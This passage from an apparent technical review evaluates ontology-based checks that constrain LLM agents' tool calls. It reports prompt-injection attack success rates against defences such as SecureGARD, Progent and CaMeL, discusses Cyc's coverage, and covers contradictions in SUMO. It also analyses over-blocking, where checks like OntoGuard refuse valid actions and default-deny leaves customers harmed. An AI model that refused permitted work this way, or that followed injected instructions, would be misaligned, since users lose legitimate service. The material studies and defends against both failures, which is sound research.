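The designers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the comparison of requirements and facts, the attack success rate rose from zero to 0.21% (one run in 477). It rose more, to 1.7% (about eight runs), without the rule that any action that changes something must serve the user's original goal or an approved change of plan. SecureGARD stores this rule as an axiom, but an ordinary program could enforce much the same rule if it had a list of the tools that change things and a way to compare calls with the plan.

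None of these experiments tested the ontology without the input processing, which would have answered the question more directly. The best evidence for the ontology comes from ASB, where 49.1% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, 4.3% succeeded against a version with the initial ontology, and none succeeded after the designers added 24 axioms derived from training runs. The added axioms therefore account for less than a tenth of the reduction. The initial ontology may account for some of the rest, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the input processing.

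On this evidence, the ontology probably provided a small part of the protection against planted instructions. It could matter more when an agent makes a mistake that no attacker caused, such as paying R18 without approval, because altering the tools' results does not prevent that. SecureGARD's attack tests do not measure this benefit.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies such mistakes directly. In its test cases, an agent breaks a rule and the tool makes the forbidden change without showing an error. The paper proposes a fixed check before each call that would change something, which needs no ontology. It also warns that blocking a bad call does not guarantee that the agent then completes the task. SecureGARD's waiting verdict helps with task completion. When its designers disabled the recovery steps, completion fell by 8.3 percentage points without attacks and 9.8 points under attack,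 while the attack success rate stayed at zero.

### What an ontology adds to a list of allowed tools

The simplest alternative to an ontology is a list of the tools that the agent may use for the task. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that such a list is too crude, using the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. The list has to include a tool that shows transactions and a tool that sends money, and with those two tools the agent can send any amount to anyone.

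Several systems fix this without an ontology. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds conditions on a call's arguments, so that an agent can, for example, send messages only to Alice. A language model writes the rules for each task and updates them as the agent learns more. A solver checks each update, and those that would widen the agent's permissions need approval. In CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, each value carries a record of its sources and of who may read it, and a policy uses this record to allow or deny a call. Sapien's own policies can refer to earlier results, so in the refund example the agent can send money only to someone who appears in last week's transactions, and only in an amount that appears there.

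A check can therefore take account of arguments, sources and history without an ontology. An ontology adds a shared description of actions, which lets one rule cover many tools, as in the store-credit example. If each tool has separate rules, somebody has to write the requirement again for each one, or a language model has to write it again for each task.

Xiong and colleagues compared SecureGARD with four systems that lack such a description. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-Flash. Tool Filter is the plain list of allowed tools, and DRIFT checks actions against rules that it can adjust during the task.

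| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack (%) | AgentDojo: successful attacks (%) | AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack (%) | AgentDyn: successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 2.8 | 73.3 | 2.2 |
| Tool Filter | 53.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Progent | 67.3 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 0.2 |
| CaMeL | 29.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DRIFT | 65.7 | 0.4 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| SecureGARD | 61.4 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 0.0 |

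SecureGARD clearly beat the plain list on both benchmarks, but its advantage over the more elaborate systems is less consistent. Progent and DRIFT completed more AgentDojo tasks than SecureGARD, and DRIFT stopped nearly every attack on that benchmark. On AgentDyn, SecureGARD completed the most tasks of any defended agent, but with GPT-4o-mini it led DRIFT by one task out of 60 (20.0% to 18.3%).

Tool Filter and CaMeL score zero on AgentDyn because both depend on a plan made at the start, as Li and colleagues point out. Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to plan again along the way, compared with only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The paper attributes Progent's difficulties to the larger number of tools, which makes it hard to write accurate rules for all of them. This is some evidence in favor of a shared description of actions, which should reduce the number of separate rules.

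The comparison may also understate what Progent can do. Shi and colleagues found that with GPT-4o, another old model, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing task completion much. When Xiong and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o-mini, 10.3% of attacks succeeded. Progent relies on a language model to write its rules, so the weaker model might explain much of the difference.

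Removing the shared description from SecureGARD tests the description more directly. Task completion on AgentDojo fell by 34.1 percentage points without attacks, from 58.8% to about 25%, and by 29.3 points under attack. This was the largest effect of any removal, and it concerns usefulness more than security. It probably overstates the case for an ontology, though, because the rest of SecureGARD is designed to receive actions already sorted into classes. Without those classes, it might do worse than a system designed around separate rules for each tool.

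The comparison left out Sapien, which would be a strong rival. Tiffany and colleagues report that it completed only a few percent fewer tasks than an unconstrained agent. They also checked whether its policies would permit any successful attack if an attacker controlled every call. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as lists of allowed tools did. These numbers are not comparable with SecureGARD's 0%, because SecureGARD's tests count only attacks that succeeded against a particular model.

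### Turning the ontology into the agent's only tools

The chemistry system that Zhou and colleagues published in February 2026 builds the ontology's rules into the agent's tools, rather than letting the model propose any action and then checking it. GPT-5 reads the schema and writes functions for creating and linking things, and the agent can change the data only through these functions.

The conversion turns formal axioms into hard constraints, which the functions enforce. For example, these determine what type of value an argument can take and which classes a relation can link. Plain-language comments in the ontology, such as an explanation of what counts as a separate step in a synthesis, become soft constraints. These go into the model's instructions, which the model may not follow.

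In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a paper describes heating a mixture at "120 C", and the agent calls the temperature tool with the unit "C". The ontology permits only "degree Celsius" and "kelvin", so the tool rejects the call and returns the two permitted values. The agent tries again with "degree Celsius" and succeeds. Like SecureGARD's waiting verdict, the refusal gives the model enough information to correct itself.

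The researchers tested the system on 30 papers about metal–organic polyhedra, cage-shaped molecules made of metal and organic parts. Human annotators had recorded 6,705 items in these papers for the system to find. Its overall F1 score was 0.826. F1 combines the share of the system's items that are correct with the share of the annotators' items that it found, and reaches 1 when both are perfect. Turning off the constraint feedback lowered the score for synthesis steps from 0.843 to 0.572, but changed the scores for the other three categories by 0.012 or less. The feedback seems to help most with long, structured records, where the model otherwise omits fields or gives steps inconsistent numbers.

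The scores also show the limits of checking form. Of the 6,414 items the system produced, 999 were wrong, even though the agent could add data only through the tools. A tool can reject "C" as a unit, but it cannot detect that the agent entered a temperature of 120 when the paper gave 210. A shop that used this design could give its agent a refund tool that looks up the manager's approval itself and does not pay a large refund without it. The tool would still pay a $90 refund on the wrong order.

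The design works only if the agent cannot bypass the tools. An agent with shell access might be able to edit the data directly, whatever the ontology requires. The design also relies on a language model to convert the axioms into code correctly, and the test did not measure conversion errors separately. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which were old by late 2026, so current models would probably score higher. The test covered only one ontology and one collection of papers, and nobody tried to attack the system.

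### Shaping what the model reads

Some systems use an ontology mainly to influence the model before it acts. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes FAOS, a business platform with more than 650 agents. Its ontology covers job roles, the concepts of each industry, and how work passes between roles. FAOS adds the relevant parts to the model's prompt as text and uses the ontology to select which tools the model sees. Some sensitive operations need a person's approval, but FAOS does not yet check the model's output against the ontology. Tuan and Sanyal argue that this is typical of current business systems.

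In the shop, this approach would put the rule about managers into the prompt. The model might follow the rule nearly every time, but if it requested R18 anyway, the ontology would not stop the payment.

Even as background information, the formal structure made little difference. Tuan and Sanyal tested three models on 50 tasks from five industries under four conditions: no background, ordinary paragraphs from the ontology's source documents, the structured ontology, and the ontology with a quality score. They ran each combination three times, for 1,800 runs in total. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 0.58 without background, 0.83 with the paragraphs and 0.77 with the ontology, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant on any of the four measures. The ontology significantly outperformed the paragraphs only on Gemma 4, and only in how well answers fitted the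 agent's assigned role.

The ontology sometimes made answers worse. Claude's score on a question about payment card security standards fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.42. The gains over no background also call for some caution, because the correct answers came from the same ontology that the agents received, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded all the answers without a comparison with human experts. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 2.5 72B, the third model, were also old by late 2026. A newer model might already know more of the material, leaving less for the ontology to add.

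Tuan and Sanyal propose to add a check on the output, in which an answer $a$ is valid if the ontology $\mathcal{O}$ does not entail its negation:

$$\mathrm{valid}(a, \mathcal{O}) \iff \mathcal{O} \not\models \neg a$$

Such a check would catch an answer that describes a refund as an order. But under the open-world assumption, it would not catch the agent falsely telling a customer that a manager had approved R18, because nothing in the record rules that out.

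## Coverage and the record of Cyc

An ontology can settle only the situations it describes. Its coverage is the share of the situations that arise for which it has both a fitting class and a rule. Coverage of terms is the share that fit some class, and coverage of rules is the share of those that some rule then decides. Overall coverage is the product of the two:

$$c = c_{\text{terms}} \times c_{\text{rules}}$$

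Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 tool calls. The ontology has a fitting class for 990 of them, and its rules settle 980 of those 990. Each kind of coverage is about 99%, and overall coverage is 98%. The ten calls without a class might be offers of a free repair. The ten with a class but no rule to settle them might be refunds in euros. These fit the refund class, but a limit in dollars doesn't settle whether the agent may make them.

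Coverage depends on which cases come up, so an ontology's size is a poor measure of it. A single rule about euros would raise the shop's coverage by a percentage point, while adding a class for every breed of dog would not raise it at all.

### How small gaps compound

Agents work in many steps, and one gap in the ontology's coverage can stop a whole task. If the ontology covers each step with probability $c$, and the steps are independent, it covers all $n$ steps of a task with probability $c^n$.

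| Coverage per step | Full coverage of 20 steps | Full coverage of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.8% | 96% | 90% |

If an ontology has a 98% chance of covering each step, a third of 20-step tasks and nearly two-thirds of 50-step tasks will contain at least one step it doesn't cover. To cover every step in nine out of ten 50-step tasks, it needs about a 99.8% chance per step.

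Independence means that a gap at one step doesn't change the chance of a gap at another. Real gaps probably cluster. Suppose the shop's ontology fails at every step of orders in euros and at no step of other orders. With 98% coverage per step, it would then cover 98% of tasks completely. In the worst case, no task has more than one gap, and the ontology covers only 60% of 20-step tasks and no 50-step tasks. For 20-step tasks, the formula's 67% is much closer to the worst case of 60% than to the best case of 98%.

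The formula also treats steps as random draws. A customer who is refused may try a more unusual request, and an attacker looks for gaps on purpose, so coverage measured in ordinary use can be too optimistic. But an agent that meets a gap can sometimes reach the same result another way, which the formula leaves out.

### What Cyc set out to cover

The largest attempt to close such gaps by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Expert systems of the time, which were programs with hand-written rules for one specialty, failed on problems their builders had not foreseen. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, proposed to give programs the general knowledge that people use when their specialist knowledge is not enough.

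Cyc's developers took articles from a one-volume encyclopedia and wrote down both what each article stated and what a reader needed to know already to understand it. In one example, two sentences report that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was saddened. A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. To make the same inference, a program needs to be given the facts that people react only to events they know about, that a person has to be alive to know about an event, and that news of famous people travels.

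The plan for Cyc was to encode about 400 articles, each as different from the rest as possible, and then add some 30,000 more by copying and editing the entry for a similar article. Most articles were a paragraph long, and the planners expected each worker to encode a paragraph a day, for a total of about 150 person-years. Second-hand accounts often quote a larger estimate from 1986, of 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

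The plan depended on a forecast about coverage. In the autumn of 1985, an average article required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that this would fall to about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand, because the entry for "lions", for example, would already contain nearly everything needed for "panthers". They acknowledged that the rate might not fall, in which case the common-sense part of the system could keep growing out of control.

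*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that the project had taken a person-century of work by 1995. The team had entered roughly a million axioms by hand, using about 100,000 concepts. Lenat thought this was close to a critical mass, after which the system could acquire more knowledge by reading and by machine learning, and he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

That takeoff never happened. Yuxi Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc* estimates that the project eventually produced about 30 million assertions and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Liu pieced these figures together from decades of talks, papers and press reports. They come to $100,000 per person-year and almost $7 per assertion. The labour was about thirteen times the 1985 forecast, although that forecast covered only the encyclopedia. Liu sometimes calls the assertions "rules", but an assertion can also be a simple fact, such as that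 Socrates is a man.

If Cyc's growing knowledge had made new knowledge much easier to add, the cost per assertion should have fallen sharply. Liu estimates that it stayed at about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and fell to about $0.70 after 2015. The fall might be a late sign of the effect that Lenat expected, but it might also reflect easier material. By then Cyc's owner had turned to commercial work, and a bank's written business rules are much easier to formalise than common-sense knowledge.

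Lenat's estimates of how much knowledge Cyc would need kept rising too. The original plan called for a million axioms, but by 1991 the estimate was about 10 million facts. In 2001 he expected Cyc to know as much as a typical person once it reached 100 million assertions, which he predicted for 2007. The builders of Cyc never had a reliable figure for the total knowledge needed, so they couldn't reliably measure what fraction of it Cyc covered.

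Few outsiders could check the numerator either. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, questioned Cyc in a short session in 1994. He told Stanford Magazine that Cyc could give the size of a typical portion of soup but showed no knowledge that people starve if they stop eating. An undated web page at the University of New Mexico, titled *CYC*, reports second-hand that Cyc impressed Pratt as an experiment but seemed unstable and fell short of what he had been led to expect. One short session can't measure coverage, but this one suggests that gaps were easy to find after ten years of work, and that they could lie in the kind of knowledge nobody thinks to write down.

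### Why Cyc's assertions hold only by default

One of Lenat's examples of common sense is "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts." Exceptions include heart surgery and total darkness. Lenat's team found that nearly all everyday knowledge has exceptions like these, which nobody can list in full.

The Cyc team first attached a numerical degree of certainty to each assertion. Lenat explains that this became unmanageable once dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, because a rule with a certainty of 0.99982 would override one with 0.99981 even though nobody had a good reason for either figure. The team dropped most of the numbers. Instead, Cyc treats an assertion as true by default, and a separate statement can specify that one assertion is less likely than another. To answer a question, the system collects arguments for and against and compares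 them.

The team also put every assertion into one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. For example, the context for the statement about noses assumes that the people can see and that there is enough light. When Cyc uses an assertion in another context, it has to bring along any assumptions that the two contexts do not share. By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of long-lived contexts, for such things as weddings, camping trips and supermarket shopping.

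The shop's rules would need the same treatment. "A refund goes back to the card that paid" is sensible unless the card has expired, and "a manager's approval is enough for a large refund" is sensible unless the manager is the customer. A simple count would treat both situations as covered, because the ontology has a fitting class and a rule for each. But the rule gives the wrong answer because its author assumed something that isn't true in that case. When a rule is missing, the check can at least report that it has no answer, whereas an unstated assumption makes it return a wrong answer with no sign of a problem.

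### Two readings of the record

Liu judges that Cyc failed, mainly by Lenat's own standard. Cyc was supposed to eventually learn by reading and then make its own discoveries, but there is no public evidence that it did either. Liu also argues that its known commercial uses were ordinary data integration, information retrieval and expert systems, which larger companies sold without any store of common sense. On this reading, the 30 million assertions added very little that a much smaller system could not have provided.

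In a 2023 paper, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Cyc on different grounds. They argued that language models produce plausible answers that are not reliably correct, whereas Cyc can show each step of its reasoning and the source of each piece of knowledge. They suggested that trustworthy AI would need both. The action checks of 2026 similarly use a model to propose actions and a logic to examine them. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agreed with Lenat that useful AI needs extensive knowledge about the world, but thought Cyc had shown the need to go beyond logic.

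Cyc also had paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that finds patients for clinical studies. A doctor can ask for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system returns candidates with the reasoning used to select them.

The clinic project provides the best figures on how far general knowledge carries over to a new task. Lenat said in 2019 that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the system, but that the project still needed about 120,000 new ones. Even with coverage that high, if an answer requires 20 assertions and each has an independent 95% chance of being in the system, all 20 are present only 36% of the time. This rough calculation shows how a system can contain nearly everything it needs and still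 fail on most questions until someone adds the missing assertions.

There is no proper test of Cyc's coverage to support either reading. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, calls coverage the major question about the system and explains why it is hard to answer. People wrote Cyc's assertions by hand, so nearly all are presumably true, and an evaluator could confirm this by checking a sample. Finding out what is missing would require a representative sample of common-sense inferences, and nobody knows how to assemble one. Davis adds that customers must have been reasonably satisfied to keep paying for 30 years, but that this is hard to interpret without knowing how they used the system.

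Davis also notes that Cyc might contain all the knowledge needed for a conclusion and still not reach it, because its inference methods are too weak, the computation takes too long, or it selects a wrong answer over the right one. This was a practical concern because Lenat's team had deliberately given up complete inference for speed and a more expressive language. An action check with a time limit can likewise fail to reach a conclusion that its ontology supports.

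Cyc's record supports the first premise of the argument from older ontologies, that large ontologies ran into gaps. This support comes more from missing evidence and missed forecasts than from measured failures. The record also gives some support to the second premise, that open-ended domains were the cause. The same people applied the same methods to general common sense and to the records of heart patients, and only the narrower project produced something outsiders could use.

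The shop is much better placed than Cyc was, because it can measure its coverage. It could run the action check for a month without blocking anything, and count the calls that lack a class or a rule. If it finds no gaps in a random sample of $N$ calls, it can be about 95% confident that the true gap rate is below $3/N$, so 600 calls without a gap would support a claim of 99.5% coverage per call. The figure holds only if future calls resemble the sample. It also doesn't count as gaps the calls that fit a class but have important features the ontology ignores.

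### OntoGuard and the valid actions it blocked

*OntoGuard* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests coverage on LLM agents by checking an agent's actions in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science with 30 types of task, such as boiling a substance or breeding plants. Most of OntoGuard's rules come from demonstrations by an expert program that solves the tasks, so the designers could vary the ontology's coverage by removing demonstrations.

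The system has two sets of rules. Behavioural rules specify which actions must come before others. To find them, OntoGuard looks at the five actions before each occurrence of a target action $\alpha$ and calculates how much of that space an earlier action $\beta$ takes up:

$$P(\beta \mid \alpha) = \frac{\text{number of times } \beta \text{ appears in the windows before } \alpha}{\text{total number of actions in those windows}}$$

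If the result exceeds a threshold, $\beta$ becomes a prerequisite for $\alpha$. But the result measures the expert's habits, not whether $\alpha$ actually requires $\beta$. If the expert always happened to read the thermometer before lighting the stove, OntoGuard could require everyone to do the same.

Environmental rules describe what objects can do and how they change. For example, a plant must flower before it can be pollinated. OntoGuard derives these rules by comparing the state of the simulation before and after each action, and fills gaps using a language model and ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. An action must satisfy both sets of rules. If it doesn't, the system blocks it and reports the broken rule to the model, which tries again. The attempt at the task fails if the model runs out of retries.

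OntoGuard scored 89.56 out of 100 across the 30 types of task, against 85.91 for DGAP, the next best system, which guides the agent with a learned score instead of explicit rules. OntoGuard's score uses the best of three runs on each task, which inflates the score of a system whose results vary. But OntoGuard also led in a test that averaged three runs on each of four tasks, completing 85.83% of attempts, compared with 82.58% for DGAP. All the LLM agents used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and a current model would probably make fewer of the mistakes that these rules catch.

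The rules also blocked actions that would have worked. In a task about connecting electrical components, the circuit can be wired in many valid ways, but the demonstrations probably contained only the standard one. ReAct, a simple agent with no such rules, completed 88% of attempts at this task, compared with 78% for OntoGuard. On a short task about finding the longest-lived animal, OntoGuard scored 91.60 with its behavioural rules and 98.50 without them.

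Liu and colleagues measured this over-blocking on 200 valid and 200 invalid actions. OntoGuard blocked 15.5% of the valid actions and let through two or three of the invalid ones. When GPT-4 judged the same actions without an ontology, it blocked 6% of the valid ones but let through nearly 60 of the invalid ones. The valid actions and OntoGuard's rules both came from expert runs, so OntoGuard probably blocks a larger share of valid actions that an expert would not have chosen.

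If each refusal ended the task, an agent would finish only about 3% of the time under these conditions ($0.845^{20}$). Yet OntoGuard completed 89% of attempts at the boiling task, which takes the expert program about 108 steps. The compounding formula fails here because the agent can try again after a refusal, and the simulation pauses while the agent chooses its next action.

The designers then removed demonstrations and tested the system on the same four tasks:

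| Demonstrations used | Attempts without an execution error (%) | Attempts that completed the task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.00 | 85.83 |
| 70% | 91.67 | 82.67 |
| 50% | 92.33 | 78.67 |
| 30% | 91.33 | 73.67 |
| 10% | 92.00 | 66.33 |
| None | 91.00 | 57.33 |

Task completion fell by 28.5 percentage points, while the share of attempts that ran without an error hardly changed. The agent kept taking possible steps, but more often in an order that did not complete the task. Over-blocking is unlikely to explain the fall, because an action with no recorded prerequisites passes the behavioural check, so fewer demonstrations mean fewer grounds for refusal. Average scores fell by more than 20 points on the two tasks that take the expert over 100 steps, and by 9 points or less on the two shorter ones. This is consistent with small gaps doing more damage over longer tasks.

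Without any demonstrations, OntoGuard completed about as many attempts as ReAct (57.33% to 56.75%). Common-sense knowledge from ConceptNet thus seems to have added almost nothing to task completion, and nearly all of the benefit seems to have come from the demonstrations. The ReAct figures need some caution, however, because two of its results on the boiling task can't both be right for the same agent. The main results give it an average score of 3.52, but in the four-task test it completed the task in 69.67% of attempts, and each completed attempt earns 100 points.

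OntoGuard calls an action "admissible" if it passes checks that mostly test whether the action is feasible or follows the expert's usual order. Opening the beehive before the plants flower is a poor move, but nobody has forbidden it. These results therefore concern how well rules drawn from examples cover the ways of doing a task. ScienceWorld has no equivalent of a rule about who may approve a refund, and a program could not reliably learn such a rule from what employees usually do.

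### When refusing does harm

The usual reply to worries about coverage is default deny, under which a gap in the ontology leads to a wrong refusal instead of a harmful action. OntoGuard argues similarly that blocking a valid action adds only a replanning step, while an irreversible mistake can do far more harm.

The loss of usefulness can be large. With SecureGARD, an agent completed fewer than half as many tasks on one benchmark, though gaps in SecureGARD's ontology may explain only part of the drop. Default deny also does not protect against a permitted call when the ontology has no term for what makes the call harmful, as with the two $120 refunds on the same coat. A $90 refund to a stranger's card would pass for the same reason if the shop let the agent choose the card and the ontology had no term for the card.

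Even a true refusal is harmless only if doing nothing is safe, as it usually is in a simulation. But suppose the shop also uses an agent to watch for fraud, and the agent notices someone placing repeated orders with a stolen card. If no rule permits the agent to freeze a customer's account, the check blocks the action, and the thief keeps shopping until a person steps in. A missing permission can be as dangerous as a missing prohibition for any agent whose job is to stop something, such as one that shuts down an overheating machine.

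A refusal can also cause harm by stopping an agent partway through a task. Suppose a customer wants to return a coat bought in euros. The agent cancels the order, which the rules allow, and then requests the refund, which is refused because the rules don't cover it. The customer now has neither the coat nor the money, even though both decisions followed the shop's policy. The shop could reduce this risk by checking the whole sequence before the first step, but that works only if the agent knows all its steps in advance. Otherwise, the shop could require the agent to start with an action it can undo.

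Passing uncovered cases to a person avoids many of these problems, as long as somebody is available and there aren't too many cases. If the shop's agent handles 300 tasks a day, each with 20 steps and 98% coverage per step, about 100 of them will contain a gap under the independence assumption. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take five hours of a manager's day. The manager might well start approving requests without looking, and the shop would then have the delays of default deny without much of its protection.

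## Consistency and the errors a reasoner cannot find

New rules close gaps in an ontology's coverage but can conflict with existing ones. An ontology is consistent if at least one interpretation, or possible world, satisfies all its axioms and facts. It is correct if its descriptions are true of the domain and its rules match what their owners intend. Consistency is much easier to achieve than correctness. If somebody types the shop's limit as $2,000 instead of $200, the ontology remains consistent, but the agent can pay ten times as much without asking a manager.

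Proving an ontology consistent doesn't show that it is accurate. *Foundational ontologies meet automatic theorem provers* (Garbacz, 2022) gives an extreme example from its tests of several very general ontologies. One of them, UFO, is meant to support the design of conceptual models. After Garbacz fixed a typing error in it, a program proved UFO consistent by finding a world that satisfied every axiom and contained only one thing. This proof doesn't show whether UFO describes any larger world well. An inconsistent ontology, however, must contain at least one error, because no world satisfies it, including the actual one.

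### How one contradiction permits everything

Suppose the shop starts to give goodwill refunds, which it pays to keep a customer happy even when it owes nothing. The ontology now has three rules. Goodwill refunds are permitted, unapproved refunds above $200 are forbidden, and nothing is both permitted and forbidden:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{Goodwill}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Permitted}(x)\\
&\mathrm{LargeRefund}(x) \wedge \neg\mathrm{Approved}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Forbidden}(x)\\
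&\neg(\mathrm{Permitted}(x) \wedge \mathrm{Forbidden}(x))
\end{aligned}$$

The agent then requests R19, a goodwill refund of $250. The action check searches the record, finds no approval, and adds the fact that nobody approved R19. The rules and facts are now inconsistent, and in classical logic an inconsistent set of statements entails every statement. For example, they entail that the agent may delete every customer's account, an action that none of the rules mentions:

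1. R19 is a goodwill refund, so R19 is permitted.
2. R19 is large and unapproved, so R19 is forbidden.
3. Nothing is both permitted and forbidden, and R19 is permitted, so R19 is not forbidden.
4. R19 is forbidden (step 2), so the statement "R19 is forbidden or deleting the accounts is permitted" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part.
5. R19 is not forbidden (step 3), so the other part must be true, and deleting the accounts is permitted.

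The same steps would prove that deleting the accounts is forbidden, or that the customer is a manager. A check that allows whatever is provably permitted would therefore allow every call. Most OWL reasoners report the inconsistency and stop processing queries, which would halt the agent instead.

If nobody adds the fact that R19 lacks approval, however, an open-world reasoner finds no contradiction. From the conflicting rules, it infers that R19 is permitted, so it is not forbidden, so a manager must have approved it, even though no manager did.

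A test before launch could easily miss this problem. Without R19, the three rules are consistent, since they all hold in a world where nobody requests a large, unapproved goodwill refund. To find the conflict in advance, the shop needs a test like the one in KAoS, which would check whether such a refund could exist. Somebody also has to make sure the test covers every pair of rules that could conflict.

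### Contradictions in SUMO

SUMO, the general ontology with about 80,000 axioms, uses a language that goes beyond first-order logic. In 2006, Horrocks and Voronkov, in *Reasoning Support for Expressive Ontology Languages Using a Theorem Prover*, adapted the theorem prover Vampire to ontologies of this kind. They tested several versions of SUMO and found contradictions in all of them. One involved ListFn, a function that makes a list out of any number of items:

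$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{VariableArity}(\mathrm{ListFn})\\
&\mathrm{TotalValued}(\mathrm{ListFn})\\
&\mathrm{VariableArity}(x) \rightarrow \neg\exists y\,\mathrm{valence}(x,y)\\
&\mathrm{TotalValued}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,\mathrm{valence}(x,y)
\end{aligned}$$

A relation's valence is its fixed number of arguments. Under the third axiom, a relation that takes a varying number of arguments has no valence. The fourth, part of a longer definition, gives a valence to every relation that always returns a value. ListFn belongs to both classes, so the two axioms together imply that it has a valence and has none. Whoever wrote the longer definition was probably thinking only of relations with a fixed number of arguments.

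A related ontology of terrorism contained a more ordinary mistake. Somebody had given two knife attacks the same name, so the ontology recorded both zero deaths and two deaths for what looked like a single attack. Another axiom implied that each attack has only one death count, so Vampire derived 0 = 2. A shop that gave two orders the same number could cause the same kind of contradiction.

Searching a whole ontology for contradictions is slow, because no particular question directs the search. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, by Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues, describes a tool that instead picks a term, collects axioms related to it, and gives a prover a few seconds to find a contradiction among them. The researchers applied it to the 2010 release of SUMO, which people had originally believed to be consistent. Of 48,600 tests, 653 found a contradiction.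 These contradictions reduced to 67 sets of conflicting axioms, and every set included the same faulty axiom, a definition of the union of two classes that used the relation "instance" where it needed "member". When the researchers removed that axiom, they found no more contradictions.

The same tool found no contradictions in a library of 146,700 mathematical formulas, more than twice as many as in the SUMO file. Size alone doesn't seem to make contradictions inevitable, which weakens one explanation of why the older ontologies had trouble. The comparison is uneven, though, because the library's theorems had to pass a proof checker, while SUMO's axioms could be asserted without proof.

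Some defects don't show up as contradictions. A team in the Basque Country rebuilt about 88% of SUMO's top and middle levels as Adimen-SUMO, using theorem provers to find and repair problems. They found redundant axioms, incorrect definitions, and axioms that failed to produce the expected conclusions. *Automatic White-Box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies* (Álvez, Hermo and colleagues, 2017) describes a faulty axiom that made any two members of the same brood siblings. Because it didn't require the two members to be different, it made each animal its own sibling. An earlier round of tests on the same version of the ontology had found no defects.

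Pease and Schulz report in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory* that SUMO's developers still typically find a few contradictions each year as provers improve. In one search, they generated 45,387 subsets of the axioms and ran the theorem prover Vampire on them for more than a day. Vampire found a contradiction with a 120-step proof that involved a cyclone in the Southern Ocean and the United Nations. The cause was an axiom that made anything located in an air stream a gas, even a bird. The developers repaired the axiom by replacing "located in" with "part of".

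Pease and Schulz add that people used SUMO productively while such contradictions remained undiscovered. This is plausible, because most questions need only a few axioms, and a proof that avoids the faulty ones is unaffected. But this is less reassuring when the reasoner checks an agent's actions, because the agent's requests determine which axioms it uses. For example, a contradiction about goodwill refunds in the shop's ontology can have no effect until the agent first tries to offer a customer $250.

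### Why a failed search does not prove consistency

A suitable first-order prover with unlimited time and memory will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none. If it has no result after a week, the ontology could still be either consistent or inconsistent. In the 2010 SUMO tests, the prover ran out of time on about 85% of the subsets. It proved some of the others consistent, but two consistent subsets can still contradict each other.

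Proving consistency requires a different method, such as finding a world in which all the axioms hold. Programs called model finders can do this for some small ontologies, but SUMO is far too large for them. Even a few hundred axioms can be too many. Garbacz ran provers and model finders on Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a general framework for scientific data with 369 axioms, and none of them settled whether it was consistent. One ran for about three hours before he stopped it. After he removed one axiom, which requires every general kind of thing to have at least one instance at some time, Vampire proved the rest consistent in less than a second.

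These runs reflect the limits of the programs and computers he used. The Basic Formal Ontology website refers to a model that proves one formal version of BFO consistent, so supplying a model can establish consistency even when an automatic search is inconclusive. Garbacz's provers did find a contradiction in TUpper, an ontology based on international standards. One of its axioms places every moment before some other moment, and another creates a final moment after all the rest.

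A consistency proof also covers only the version that the program reads. Benzmüller and Ziener (2013) warn in *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies* that a translation of an ontology into another logic may be unfaithful to the original even if it is proved consistent. The shop would face this risk if it wrote its rules in English and had a language model turn them into axioms.

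### Content errors in SNOMED CT

The developers of SNOMED CT, the terminology for health records, chose a much weaker logic than SUMO's, from a family called EL, for which a program called a classifier can always finish its work. *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance* (Wei and Bodenreider, 2010) distinguishes logical errors, which create a conflict that the classifier can detect, from content errors, such as a wrong or missing relation between two concepts, which create no conflict. The developers corrected all logical errors before each release, so only content errors were left for users.

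The form of EL that SNOMED CT used could not express that two classes have no members in common. If an editor had placed a concept under both "procedure" and "body structure", the classifier would have accepted it. López-García and Schulz (2016) point out in *Structural Patterns under X-Rays* that the classifier could not find any of the editors' hierarchical links inconsistent. SNOMED CT therefore had far fewer contradictions than SUMO, but this is not evidence that it had fewer mistakes.

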